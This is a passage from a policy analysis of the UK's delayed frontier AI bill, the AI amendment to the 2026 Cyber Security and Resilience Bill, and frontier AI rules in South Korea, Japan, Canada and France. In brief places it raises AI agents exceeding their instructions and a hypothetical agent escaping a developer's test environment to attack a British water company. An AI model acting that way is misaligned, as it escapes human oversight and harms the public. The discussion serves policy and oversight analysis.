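The copyright dispute was also partly about investment. AI companies wanted permission to train on British works, and the government had proposed the opt-out partly to attract them. If ministers delayed the bill because they could not satisfy both artists and developers, the wish to attract developers helped cause the delay. That motive is different from fear that a safety law would drive developers away, and ministers could have avoided this delay by handling safety separately from copyright.

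### Parliamentary time and changes of minister

A lack of parliamentary time does not seem to explain the delay, although governments always have more bills than time to pass them. A shortage of time should also have held up other short bills from the same department, and a long session should have eased it. The session that began in July 2024 lasted until the spring of 2026, nearly twice the usual length, and in that time the technology department passed its data bill and introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Ministers then found room for 37 bills in the next session. A bill to put an existing code into law would have needed little of that time.

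Lack of time is a more convincing explanation for the delay in July 2024, when ministers had been in office for less than two weeks. Labour had prepared other measures in detail, but the AI bill had no published draft. The new government might well have pulled it because it was not ready, though nobody has said so on the record.

Changes of minister explain some of the later delay. Kyle and Clark, who had promised a bill, left the department in September 2025, and their successors, Kendall and Narayan, had made no such promise. By May 2026 Starmer was fighting for his position, which gave him little reason to start an argument with technology companies. Lawless reported for the Associated Press that a senior Cabinet minister, Wes Streeting, had resigned to challenge him, and that Burnham was expected to challenge him too if he won a seat in Parliament.

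But the turnover of ministers cannot have started the delay, because Kyle ran the department for 14 months and was still in charge when the bill was first postponed. If a weak or distracted prime minister had caused the delay, Burnham's arrival should have ended it. He gave AI more attention than Starmer had, and his team had worried about "unfettered tech boosterism" before he took office, according to a Financial Times report that Liam Byrne put to Narayan at the Business and Trade Committee in July. Burnham still put the international agreement first.

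### Doubt about what to legislate

Ministers may have been unsure what the law should contain. If so, they would probably have revised their plans as they learned more and asked outsiders for help.

In five months Kyle's simple bill became a bill about artificial general intelligence, and two months later it became a comprehensive bill that included copyright. Ministers had good reason to reconsider. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones and had reportedly cost far less to train. Labour had promised to regulate "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models, but Vallance told MPs in February that there would be "more than a handful of companies creating large language models". A law based on the voluntary code would have bound companies that had signed the code, but ministers now had to decide what to do about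 a foreign company that had not.

Vallance also told MPs it was "pretty pointless" for one country to have completely bespoke regulation, since AI companies sell the same products worldwide. Burnham and Reynolds made much the same argument nearly two years later. This suggests that at least some ministers believed it and did not invent it in 2026 to excuse the delay. But a minister worried about upsetting Washington or losing investors would also make this argument.

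The main weakness of this explanation is the missing consultation, which ministers promised in January 2025, were still preparing in July and had not published by September. Governments consult to settle doubts such as which models to cover, and publishing a list of questions would not have committed ministers to anything, so uncertainty was a reason to publish. The delay fits better with fear of how companies or the American government would react, because they would have taken even a consultation as a sign that Britain was serious.

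Doubt is also hard to reconcile with Kyle's evidence in December 2024. He sounded as if he had decided what to do, and the tasks he described were modest. He may have been overconfident, since turning a voluntary code into law means defining terms that companies had left vague. But if he had discovered the difficulty only when officials began drafting, he could have told Parliament without embarrassment.

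### What the record can and cannot separate

Ministers could have brought the bill forward at five points, and they may not have delayed it for the same reason each time. The table compares each explanation with those five points.

| | July 2024: left out of the King's Speech | Winter 2024–25: postponed | June 2025: replaced by a wider bill | May 2026: left out again | Autumn 2026: international agreement first |
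|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Competition for investment** | Possible, but no evidence | One anonymous source; ministers' general remarks fit | Poor fit | Possible | Reynolds spoke of losing access to models |
| **American pressure** | Not from Trump | The timing fits; no direct evidence | Possible | Possible, with the tech deal suspended | Poor fit with Burnham's speech |
| **Copyright** | Too early | Weak | Good fit; press report and Vallance's remark | Dispute still unsettled | Narayan cited copyright law as a substitute for a bill |
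| **Time and turnover** | Plausible for a new government | Poor fit | Poor fit | Plausible | Poor fit |
| **Doubt about content** | Plausible | Some support from Vallance | Plausible | Possible, but no consultation | Fits the stated policy |

Copyright is the best-supported cause of the delay after June 2025. For the winter before, when the short bill was lost, the evidence points to Trump's return to office, but it cannot show whether ministers feared his government, losing companies to a less regulated America, or both. The July 2024 decision remains unexplained. Competition for investment probably contributed, since ministers mentioned investment so often when discussing the bill, but nothing published shows that they would have legislated without that competition.

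Missing the first chance to introduce the bill probably mattered more than any later decision. If ministers had introduced it in the autumn of 2024, it would already have been in Parliament when Trump took office and the copyright dispute grew, and they would have had to withdraw it publicly if they wanted to drop it. Instead, each new difficulty gave them another reason to wait, and they never had to defend a decision to stop.

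Government papers could help show which explanation is right. Dated drafts of the bill would show whether one existed before Christmas 2024 and whether it covered copyright. The Cabinet committee that allocates parliamentary time would have a record of whether the technology department asked for a slot and why it did not get one. Before a department publishes a consultation, it normally asks other departments to agree. A Treasury reply objecting on investment grounds would support the critics, especially if it was written before the American election. A Foreign Office reply or a telegram from Washington reporting American objections would support the rival explanation.

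The absence of the frontier bill from the published Mandelson papers would prove very little, because the search that produced them left out most of the relevant material. The Cabinet Office's *Part of a Return to an Address* (2026) explains that departments looked for Mandelson's direct exchanges with ministers, senior advisers and the most senior officials. They did not include diplomatic telegrams, briefing materials or the minutes of formal committees. The government also withheld some documents because of a police investigation and blacked out the names of some companies. Mandelson refused a request from officials for material on his personal phone.

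The Commons obtained those papers through a humble address, a motion that requires the government to hand over documents. It could use another to ask for the papers on the AI bill. MPs could also question Kyle again. He publicly promised the bill after Trump's victory and was in charge when it was first postponed, so he should know who objected and whether anyone did so before November 2024.

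## What the 2026 cyber security powers reach

While the frontier bill was delayed, the government sought some power over AI developers through a different law. In October 2026 it tabled an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect services such as hospitals, electricity and water from hacking and other failures. The amendment tests whether British law can bind companies in California, and whether the government will try to regulate companies whose investment it wants.

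### How AI got into the bill

The government introduced the bill in the Commons on 12 November 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). The bill updates 2018 regulations that require operators of essential services to secure their computer systems and report serious disruption. At first it contained nothing aimed at AI developers.

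MPs tried to add AI provisions to the cyber security bill. In February 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative shadow minister, proposed that incident reports should state whether a machine learning system had failed in a way new to its sector, even if someone had prevented the damage (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). Eleven MPs backed Alex Sobel's emergency shutdown clause, but the government did not, Computer Weekly reported. In mid-July parliamentarians were still complaining of an "AI-shaped hole" in the bill (Howse, *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn*, 2026).

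In September, ministers rejected the peers' "kill switch" but were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). On 8 October, the government was still struggling to agree how far AI rules should go and which risks they should address (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*).

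Four days later, in a written statement to MPs titled *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Kanishka Narayan (2026) said Britain could not rely on AI developers alone to judge and control the dangers of their own products. He said AI agents were increasingly able to act on their own, and Britain had to prepare for serious incidents in which they went beyond their instructions. He was considering how the bill could help the authorities learn of near misses, understand AI incidents and reduce AI risks that spread from one organisation to another. The near misses he describes closely resemble the prevented failures in Spencer's amendment eight months earlier.

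Narayan told Labour's conference that a frontier AI bill was unnecessary. Weeks later, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release a system if they could not control its risks. The two positions are compatible if he opposed a general law on frontier models but not AI duties within a security law. The government tabled its amendment on 19 October, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

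### From a British hospital to a developer abroad

The bill mainly regulates services, and it can reach an AI developer through customers that depend on the developer. The UK government's *Summary of the Bill*, which predates the AI amendment, explains most of how this works.

1. **An essential service.** The existing regulations cover energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure, along with cloud computing, search engines and online marketplaces. The bill adds data centres, companies that run other organisations' IT, and large firms that control when smart appliances draw electricity.
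2. **A critical supplier.** A regulator can designate a company that supplies one of these services. Under the bill as introduced, the company must supply the service directly and rely on computer systems to do so. The regulator must also believe that an incident affecting those systems could disrupt the service, with a significant effect on the economy or daily life.
3. **Duties.** Once designated, the supplier has to meet core security requirements and report incidents, as DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) explains.

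The government's example is a company that analysed blood tests for the NHS, which hackers attacked in June 2024. Although the hackers did not attack any hospital, hospitals relied on the company and had to postpone more than 11,000 appointments and procedures. The attack also contributed to a patient's death.

A frontier developer could end up in the same position. For example, an NHS trust might pay an American company for a model that decides which scans a doctor should see first. If hackers altered the model, or it began to behave unpredictably, urgent cases could wait for days. The health regulator could designate the developer because of that risk. The bill covers companies that provide relevant services in Britain, wherever they are established, according to the law firm Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. For the developer, this works as a market rule,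 but only in one part of the market.

Smith argues that an energy company or data centre could bring a developer into scope just by using its model or building on an open-weight one. The requirement for direct supply makes this less certain. Many organisations buy AI as a feature of another company's software, so their direct supplier is the software company rather than the developer. An electricity company that downloads an open-weight model may never have dealt with the developer. The developer also could not repair or withdraw that copy, so a duty to keep it secure would be hard to meet.

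Twelve regulators share the work, so a developer that supplied several sectors might answer to several of them. In health alone, the regulators are the health department in England, the Welsh and Scottish ministers, and the Department of Finance in Northern Ireland. Few of these bodies employ people who can examine a frontier model. Lord Clement-Jones proposed a parliamentary amendment to give AISI its own "standards, inspection and enforcement powers". That would put the legal power and the technical skill in one body, but it would also make AISI a regulator, which ministers have insisted it is not.

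### Whether Britain could enforce its demands

International law lets a country make rules for foreigners whose conduct affects it, but does not let it enforce them on another country's soil without that country's permission. The international court at The Hague drew this distinction in the *Lotus* case of 1927, after a French ship collided with a Turkish one. A British regulator may therefore demand documents from a company in San Francisco, but it cannot send inspectors to search its offices.

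Britain has had mixed results regulating other foreign technology companies. In 2022 the data protection regulator fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, more than £7.5 million for collecting pictures of British people from the internet. A tribunal overturned the fine the next year, ruling that the law did not cover Clearview's work for foreign police forces. In October 2025, more than three years after the fine, a higher tribunal sided with the regulator on jurisdiction. That same month the media regulator, Ofcom, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer a request for information. 4chan refused to pay and had already sued Ofcom in an American court.

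Frontier developers would find it harder to ignore a regulator than 4chan does, because they have staff in London, many paying customers and contracts or memoranda with the government. A regulator can also act on the customer, which is always within its jurisdiction. If a developer refused to explain how its model had failed, officials would not need an American court's help to press a hospital to stop using it. Other late amendments would strengthen this pressure by letting ministers restrict risky technology suppliers (Townsend, 2026, *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure*).

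The American government could still interfere, as it did with Anthropic's models in June. If Britain demanded to inspect a model and Washington ordered the company not to show it, the company would almost certainly obey Washington.

### What officials could demand

Smith describes the October clause as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their platforms and make developers test their own models, with sanctions for those that refuse. The government's stated purpose is narrower, which Telecompaper described as finding out how AI cyber security incidents happen and preventing a recurrence.

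How far these descriptions conflict depends on what triggers the powers. If officials can act only after an incident or a near miss, the system will resemble air accident investigation, in which inspectors study what went wrong and publish the lessons. If they can also inspect a company because it supplies an important service, the system will be closer to bank supervision, in which officials look for trouble before it starts. The second system could involve developers every year.

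Ministers plan to settle much of the detail here, and in the rest of the bill, later through consultation with industry and secondary legislation (detailed rules made by ministers under powers in an Act). In June the government expected only a few provisions to start when the bill became law or two months afterwards, including the power to extend the regime to new sectors and impose new security requirements. The rules on critical suppliers, incident reporting and emergency directions need secondary legislation first, and companies will then get time to adjust. A frontier developer may therefore have no new duties for many months after the bill passes.

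The bill's reporting duty is already fairly clear. A regulated company would have to notify its regulator within 24 hours of learning about a serious incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours, with copies to the National Cyber Security Centre. At present, companies report only after significant disruption. The bill would add breaches that could cause serious harm but have not yet done so, such as when hackers enter a hospital's systems and wait before locking staff out. Data centres and providers of digital and managed services would also have to warn affected customers.

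For serious breaches, the bill as introduced allows fines of up to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Whitehead, Gardener and colleagues note in *The UK's proposed Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* that the EU's equivalent cyber security law, NIS 2, envisages a cap of €10 million or 2%. A developer with a turnover of £20 billion could in theory be fined £800 million under the UK bill, far more than for violating California's frontier law.

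The amendments tabled in October would also allow the authorities to share information abroad only with the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence partners, which include the United States. This should ease one of developers' worries, that details of a model's weaknesses will spread widely.

### How the powers compare with a frontier law

A frontier AI law of the kind Labour promised would cover a model from training to use. The cyber bill is relevant mainly when something threatens an essential service, so it addresses some of the same issues well and others hardly at all.

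| Possible duty | What the cyber bill offers |
|---|---|
| Access before release | No general right. A model that nobody can buy yet does not supply a hospital. |
| Training and use inside the company | Little or nothing, unless the developer's own systems support an essential service. |
| Incident reporting | Yes for regulated companies. Ministers are considering how to add AI near misses. |
| An order to halt | No general power. Ministers could direct regulated organisations in a national security emergency. |

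If an AI agent escaped from a developer's test environment in California and broke into a British water company, the water company would have to report the attack within 24 hours. The developer would have to report it only if a regulator had designated the developer as a critical supplier or the new AI rules applied. The developer might know the cause days before the British authorities did. If the agent escaped but attacked nobody in Britain, the ordinary reporting rules would not apply, although this is the kind of warning safety researchers most want.

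The power of direction comes closest to an order to halt. It was originally meant to let the government tell regulators and regulated organisations how to respond to imminent threats to national security. In August ministers proposed amendments, listed by UK Parliament, that would describe it as a power to give directions "in particular circumstances involving a risk to national security interests". A direction could presumably make power stations disconnect a dangerous AI system, but it would not stop an ordinary business from using the same system. The power falls well short of the "last-resort" powers Sobel proposed in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), which would have been accompanied by reports on dangers such as AI that could "escape human oversight".

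Ministers negotiated access to models before release separately. Narayan said in his October statement that the government had spent several weeks working with the developers and the American government to "retain access" for AISI to the most powerful models before their release. The talks had included a meeting of developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland and discussions at the United Nations in New York. AISI was now evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

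This partly repairs the damage that September's disputes did to the case for testing by agreement. It also confirms how much the arrangement depends on Washington. The prospect of new legal powers may have helped British negotiators, or the need to keep access may have persuaded ministers to leave pre-release testing out of the bill; the timing is consistent with either.

### The argument over scrutiny and access

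Smith accepts that AI is risky and that the government has a role in reducing the danger, but she objects that ministers sought wide powers at the last moment. They tabled the clause at the last stage where peers could make substantial changes, and she expected the debate on Monday 26 October to be the only real chance for either House to examine it.

She was right that Parliament had little time. A Commons committee had gone through the original bill in February. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that MPs debated further clauses on 16 June, four months before the AI clause existed. MPs had another opportunity on 24 November, when they considered the Lords amendments. But such debates usually cover many amendments in a few hours, and they give MPs no chance to question witnesses.

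Later consultation only partly makes up for this. Companies and campaigners will be able to comment on the detailed rules, but Parliament can normally only accept or reject secondary legislation as a whole, and very rarely rejects it. A narrow frontier bill with its own committee stage would have given critics more influence over the text. Ministers who avoided such a bill to reassure developers may have left them with a vaguer law.

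Supporters of broad powers can reply that without them the law would arrive too late. Martin (2026) reports in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that the cyber bill has been in development for more than five years. If Parliament had fixed the technical details at the start, they would describe the AI of 2021. The Lords National Resilience Committee, whose report Martin covered, thought the bill did too little. It wanted wider regulation, and regulators with enough money and staff to enforce it. The bill would let regulators recover their full costs from the companies they oversee, which should help with the money, but AI expertise is scarce and will be harder to find.

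Smith's other objection concerns access to American models, which British defenders need to find weaknesses before criminals do. She pointed out that researchers had recently used OpenAI's tools to help find a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Narayan said that in two government trials, officials used frontier AI to find and deal with 1,352 weaknesses in the software of 18 departments. Regulation that delayed such tools could make Britain easier to attack.

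Her figures for past delays mostly reflect data protection law, but the danger she describes could take a form she did not mention. A developer can escape duties that apply only to critical suppliers by no longer selling to the customers that trigger them, without leaving Britain. The company invented earlier earns £200 million a year in profit from British customers. If only £15 million of that came from hospitals, power companies and other essential services, and the duties cost £20 million a year, the company would be £5 million a year better off dropping those customers. Under a frontier law covering all its British sales, it would have to give up the full £200 million to avoid the same cost, so it would stay.

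A narrow rule can therefore be easier to escape than a broad one, and the customers that lost out would be those the bill is meant to protect. The remedy is to keep the duties inexpensive. A developer that already investigates its incidents would spend little on reporting them to a regulator, but repeated inspections by several regulators could be expensive. Before adding the AI clause, the government estimated that the whole bill would cost less than £150 million a year across all the organisations it covers.

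### What the amendment does to the critics' theory

The October amendment is strong evidence against the boldest version of the structural claim, that competition for investment prevents a middle power from binding frontier developers at all. Ministers had spent two years promoting Britain to these developers and had welcomed their new London offices in the spring, but still proposed powers to inspect the companies and test their models.

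A more moderate version of the theory remains plausible, in which competition influences the kind of rule a government chooses. The cyber powers apply according to where the customer is, so a developer can't avoid them by moving its researchers to Paris. The theory predicts that such rules are the easiest for a competing country to adopt. Ministers also left out the duties that developers have opposed most strongly elsewhere, such as compulsory independent checks before release, which Jonathan Reynolds has since rejected.

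The change of course owed a good deal to the incidents of 2026, which raised the value that ministers placed on a rule (B in the earlier calculation), while the expected loss of investment probably changed little. This fits the view that competition is one consideration among several, and that a sufficiently alarming danger can outweigh it. It is less encouraging for anyone who wants safeguards in place before a danger appears, because the change followed the incidents.

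Choosing a security bill also made the step easier. A minister who asks for power over AI companies in general has to explain its effect on growth, but few people object to protecting hospitals from hackers. The American government cited national security when it cut off Anthropic's models in June, so it would struggle to object in principle to Britain doing something milder for the same reason. Regulators, rather than the AI minister, would designate critical suppliers. This separates those decisions from the effort to attract investment, but only modestly, because several of the 12 regulators are government departments and the bill lets ministers set priorities for all of them.

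The powers are not yet law. The Lords were due to consider the Commons' latest changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even after the bill passes, ministers will have to write the AI rules, and lobbying could narrow them as it narrowed the American bills. A power that nobody dared to use would support the critics' theory almost as well as no power at all. A harder test of the theory will come when a regulator wants to designate an American developer that objects, while other parts of the government are asking that company to build a data centre.

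## Whether other middle powers have regulated frontier developers

Competition for investment has not stopped all middle powers from regulating frontier developers. South Korea, Japan, Canada and France compete with Britain for investment from foreign AI companies, and all four support AI companies of their own. The best known of these are Cohere in Toronto and Mistral in Paris, which both build language models. Unlike Britain, two of the four countries have binding rules on the largest models. South Korea passed its own law, and France comes under the European Union's AI Act.

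| | South Korea | Japan | Canada | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Efforts to attract or build frontier AI** | Chips and data for four national teams | Subsidised computing for Japanese developers | C$2 billion for computing power, and up to C$240 million for Cohere | €109 billion of announced investment, and a state bank's stake in Mistral |
| **Main law** | AI Basic Act | AI promotion law | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which lapsed | EU AI Act |
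| **Duties on the largest models** | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents, report to the ministry | Cooperate with government policy | A voluntary code only | Assess and reduce severe risks, report incidents, give officials access |
| **Foreign developers** | Covered | Covered | The lapsed bill would have covered them | Covered |
| **Maximum penalty** | 30 million won (about £15,000) | None | None under the code; C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue in the bill | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
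| **Start** | January 2026, with most fines deferred for at least a year | 2025 | The code dates from 2023 | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| **Investment as a reason for weaker or later rules** | The government cited the burden on business; companies cited investment | Yes, along with slow use of AI | Not for the lapse, but growth was a reason not to revive the bill | France wanted to protect its own developer |

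### Why South Korea is the hardest case

South Korea has almost every reason the structural theory gives for not regulating. Its economy is about half the size of Britain's, so a developer would lose less by withholding a model there. It relies on American troops for its defence and on American buyers for many of its exports. The government also wants the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers, an aim it repeated in 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), the national AI action plan.

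South Korea is trying to create national champions too. The law firm Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026) describes a state project in which four teams receive graphics processors and help with buying data. The science ministry reviews the teams every six months and will reduce their number by 2027.

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, three weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol tried to impose martial law. A subcommittee had merged 20 AI bills introduced since June into one, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*. Most of the law promotes the industry. In the list of headings published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), 17 articles concern AI technology and the AI industry, and only Article 32 concerns the safety of the largest models. Putting both in one law probably made it easier for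 the industry's supporters to accept the duties.

Article 32 requires a developer to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The developer must send the results to the ministry but does not need its approval before releasing a model.

South Korea's law applies to conduct abroad that affects users or the market in South Korea, and larger foreign companies without an office there must appoint a local representative. The American International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* lists three thresholds, any one of which triggers this requirement: worldwide revenue of 1 trillion won (about $660 million), revenue of 10 billion won from AI services, or a million daily users in the country. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* named those two companies as likely to be affected.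 If the ministry suspects a breach, it can inspect a company's premises, demand its records and order it to stop, none of which Britain's AISI can do.

American groups objected while the ministry was writing the detailed rules. CCIA (2025), a trade association for technology companies, wanted the transparency duties to fall on businesses that deploy AI instead of those that develop it. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, called the computing threshold a blunt obligation in *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* and said the law burdened firms with paperwork. Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the ministry kept the rules largely as drafted and refused to suspend the duties, though it suspended fines.

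Korea's law did not visibly deter developers. In September 2025, nine months after the vote, OpenAI launched a Korean subsidiary, and the next month it announced plans for data centres with Samsung and SK. Anthropic said that October that it would open an office in Seoul. All of this came before the duties took effect, and the data centre plans were preliminary, so this does not prove that the law is harmless. But investors who saw any frontier law as a reason to avoid a country would have had months to act on that view.

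### Whether the Korean law has much effect

Just before South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect, officials believed that it covered no existing model, Korean or foreign (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). Article 32 applies only to a system that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, uses the most advanced technology, and threatens serious harm to fundamental rights (윤, 2026, *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니*).

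The computing condition alone is unlikely to have excluded every model. The research organisation Epoch AI had estimated that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about five times as much computing as the threshold. Either the ministry did not rely on such estimates, since developers rarely publish the true figure, or it thought that no model met the other two conditions. Neither of those is numerical, so developers would have plenty of room to dispute whether their models met them. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk at 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the Korean figure, and can also designate smaller models, as CSIS noted.

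A company that broke the safety duties would first receive an order to correct the breach, and would face a fine only if it ignored the order. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, while California's maximum for one violation is roughly 50 times as high. For a company thinking only of money, paying the fine would be cheaper than employing one engineer to comply. Large companies usually obey official orders for other reasons, including their reputation and their hopes of winning government contracts, so the fine adds very little incentive.

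The ministry has also collected few fines, if any, because it promised a grace period of at least a year without investigations or penalties, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths. On 8 December 2026 the newspaper ETNews reported that the Korea Enterprises Federation, which represents employers, had asked to extend the grace period, which was due to end the following month. The federation argued that fining companies before the detailed standards were settled would cause confusion and increase their regulatory risk. Smaller companies and start-ups also said they were unprepared.

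It is mostly companies that mention investment in this debate. In October Amazon's cloud computing business praised the government for spending the first year on guidance instead of punishment, and warned that differing national rules discourage investment in AI (심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*). Officials talked more about the burden on Korean firms. Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister responsible, told reporters in January that the law passed "because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going," not because it was perfect.

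Members of the National Assembly proposed nine amendments to the law between 22 June and 3 August 2026 (안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). A bill from Kim Sung-won, of the conservative People Power Party, and his co-sponsors would let the state designate and manage models that endanger national security or public safety, which would avoid the argument about computing power and rights. Another bill would make companies set limits in advance on what AI agents may do. Other proposals would loosen the law, such as by exempting minor edits to pictures from the labelling rules. In November the presidential AI council decided that the government should generally amend existing laws before writing new ones (김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*), so these amendments are the most likely route to stronger frontier duties.

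South Korea has therefore shown that a middle power competing for investment can impose legal duties on foreign frontier developers, but not that such a country would impose costly ones. Its legislators now have a statute they can strengthen and a ministry with powers of inspection. British MPs who wanted the same would have to start with a new bill or the cyber security amendment.

South Korea has also acted against a foreign AI company under another law. In February 2025 its data protection authority announced a halt to new downloads of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's app over privacy concerns. Downloads resumed about two months later, after the company changed its privacy policy. As in Italy's dispute with OpenAI, the developer complied rather than leave the country, though DeepSeek did not have the American government's backing.

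### Japan's choice and Canada's lost bill

Japan considered binding rules before it settled on a law without penalties. In February 2024, a group within the governing Liberal Democratic Party outlined a law that would have required developers of the largest models to test them for safety, including through outside testers, and report to the government, with penalties for noncompliance. In April, Microsoft announced a $2.9 billion investment in Japan, and OpenAI opened its first Asian office, in Tokyo. The outline evidently did not deter either company, though they may not have taken it seriously because it was only a party proposal.

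In May 2025, Japan's parliament passed a law that tells companies that develop or use AI to cooperate with government measures. It also lets the government investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then offer guidance or advice. The law covers foreign companies, but companies that ignore the advice face no fine. In its summary of the bill, the government said it was acting because Japan was behind in developing and using AI and many of its people were anxious about the technology. Ministers said they wanted Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

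This fits the structural theory better than anything in South Korea, because the desire to catch up influenced the law from the beginning. But Japan also has a long tradition of regulating by official guidance, which companies often follow without being forced to, and it had centred its international AI policy on voluntary rules when it chaired the G7 in 2023, so a Japanese government with no interest in foreign investment might well have written a similar law.

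Canada came closer to strict rules. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, as part of a larger bill on privacy. It originally covered "high-impact" systems, and in late 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed adding duties for general-purpose ones. Developers would have had to assess possible harms, reduce them and report serious incidents. For the gravest offences, the bill proposed fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

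The bill died on 6 January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced his resignation as prime minister and Parliament's session ended. Investment had little to do with its failure. The bill had spent two and a half years in Parliament, where critics complained that it left too much for ministers to decide and that the government had consulted too narrowly. Some opponents thought it too weak, and others thought it too strict.

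Canada's decision not to revive its earlier AI proposals is better evidence about the role of investment. Evan Solomon, whom Mark Carney appointed as Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, said the next month that the government would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on ensuring the economy benefited. He promised to keep parts of the proposals, particularly on privacy, but said the government would not bring them back in full. Some Canadian businesses had wanted this approach for years. When the government published its voluntary code in 2023, Tobi Lütke, head of the e-commerce company Shopify, refused to support it and suggested that other countries should regulate while Canada told companies to "come build here".

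Lütke was recommending that Canada take the selfish option in the two-country contest described earlier, in which each government gains by leaving regulation to its rival. But in Canada, as in Britain, pressure from Washington is hard to separate from competition for investment. In June 2025, the month Solomon set out his approach, Canada dropped a tax on digital services because Donald Trump had broken off trade talks over it.

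### How France tried to protect Mistral

France had its own developer to protect, which gave it a different reason to resist frontier rules. Three former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. It raised €105 million within weeks, some of it from Bpifrance, the state investment bank. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, advised the company and owned shares in it.

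The EU was then negotiating its AI Act. The European Parliament wanted duties on developers of "foundation models", the large models that other companies build products on. Spain, which was chairing the talks between governments, proposed a compromise with stricter duties for the most powerful models. In November 2023 French, German and Italian officials rejected it, and one negotiating session broke up early. The three governments then circulated a paper proposing that developers follow a code of conduct and publish basic information about their models, with no penalties at first. They argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying technology.

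Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December that kept binding duties. President Emmanuel Macron complained three days later that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented. France accepted the text in February 2024. Later that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Some members of the European Parliament were angry because French officials had presented Mistral as Europe's independent alternative to the American companies.

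Mistral did not need to threaten to leave France to get this help, because ministers feared that the rules would hold back a young company while its American rivals could easily afford to comply. A national champion can therefore discourage regulation even when no foreign investment is at stake. If France had wanted only to attract American laboratories, it would have had less reason to fight rules that applied to their models in Europe wherever they put their staff.

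The episode is relevant to Britain's stake in Ineffable Intelligence, though having a national champion does not fully explain a country's position on regulation. Germany had a smaller developer, Aleph Alpha, but Italy had no comparable company and took the same position. South Korea had several would-be champions and passed a law anyway. Korean companies do make an argument against stricter rules that resembles the French one. At a seminar held by the presidential AI council in October 2026, Kim Sung-hoon, the head of Upstage, one of the companies the state chose for its national model project, said that slowing development at home would make the gap with the big foreign companies permanent (iNews24). Kim thought Korea should first develop AI that improves itself and consider slowing down afterwards, but the safeguards would then come after the danger they are meant to prevent.

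American export controls may strengthen this attitude. Ha Jung-woo, the council's standing vice-chairman, warned in August that restrictions like those on Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June could return at any time, and said Korea had to keep building its own AI (Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). The more a government sees its own developer as insurance against being cut off, the less it will want to burden that developer. It could avoid the conflict by setting the regulatory threshold above that developer's models. The EU's threshold had this effect for a while. In December 2023 it probably covered OpenAI's GPT-4 but nothing from Mistral, though Epoch AI estimates that Mistral crossed it the following summer.

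### What France could not do alone

France won minor changes to the EU's AI Act but could not remove its duties, because blocking an EU law takes at least four member states with more than 35% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy have about 47% of the population but were one country short. The European Commission, not the French government, enforces the Act's duties on general-purpose models, so French ministers cannot offer Mistral or OpenAI an exemption in return for a data centre.

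Pooling, in which several states adopt the same rule together, prevents a company from playing them off against one another. It also makes withholding a model more expensive, since the company would lose customers in all those countries at once.

Suppose a demanding safety test costs a developer £300 million a year, an invented and deliberately high figure. If the company earns £200 million a year from British customers, it will stop selling to them. Japan, South Korea, Canada and Britain together have about 285 million people, roughly four times Britain's population. If one test satisfied all four governments and the company earned as much per person in each country, it would make about £800 million a year and would stay. If each government required its own £300 million test, the tests would cost £1,200 million a year and the company would leave all four markets.

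France's experience suggests that investors accept rules shared across the EU. In February 2025, six months after the AI Act became law, Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, much of it for data centres powered by the country's plentiful nuclear electricity. Like Britain's totals, this figure counted announced investment, and the Act's duties on frontier developers had not yet taken effect. Those duties also gave investors no reason to avoid France, because they apply to developers that sell in the EU wherever they are based.

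### Britain's options outside the EU

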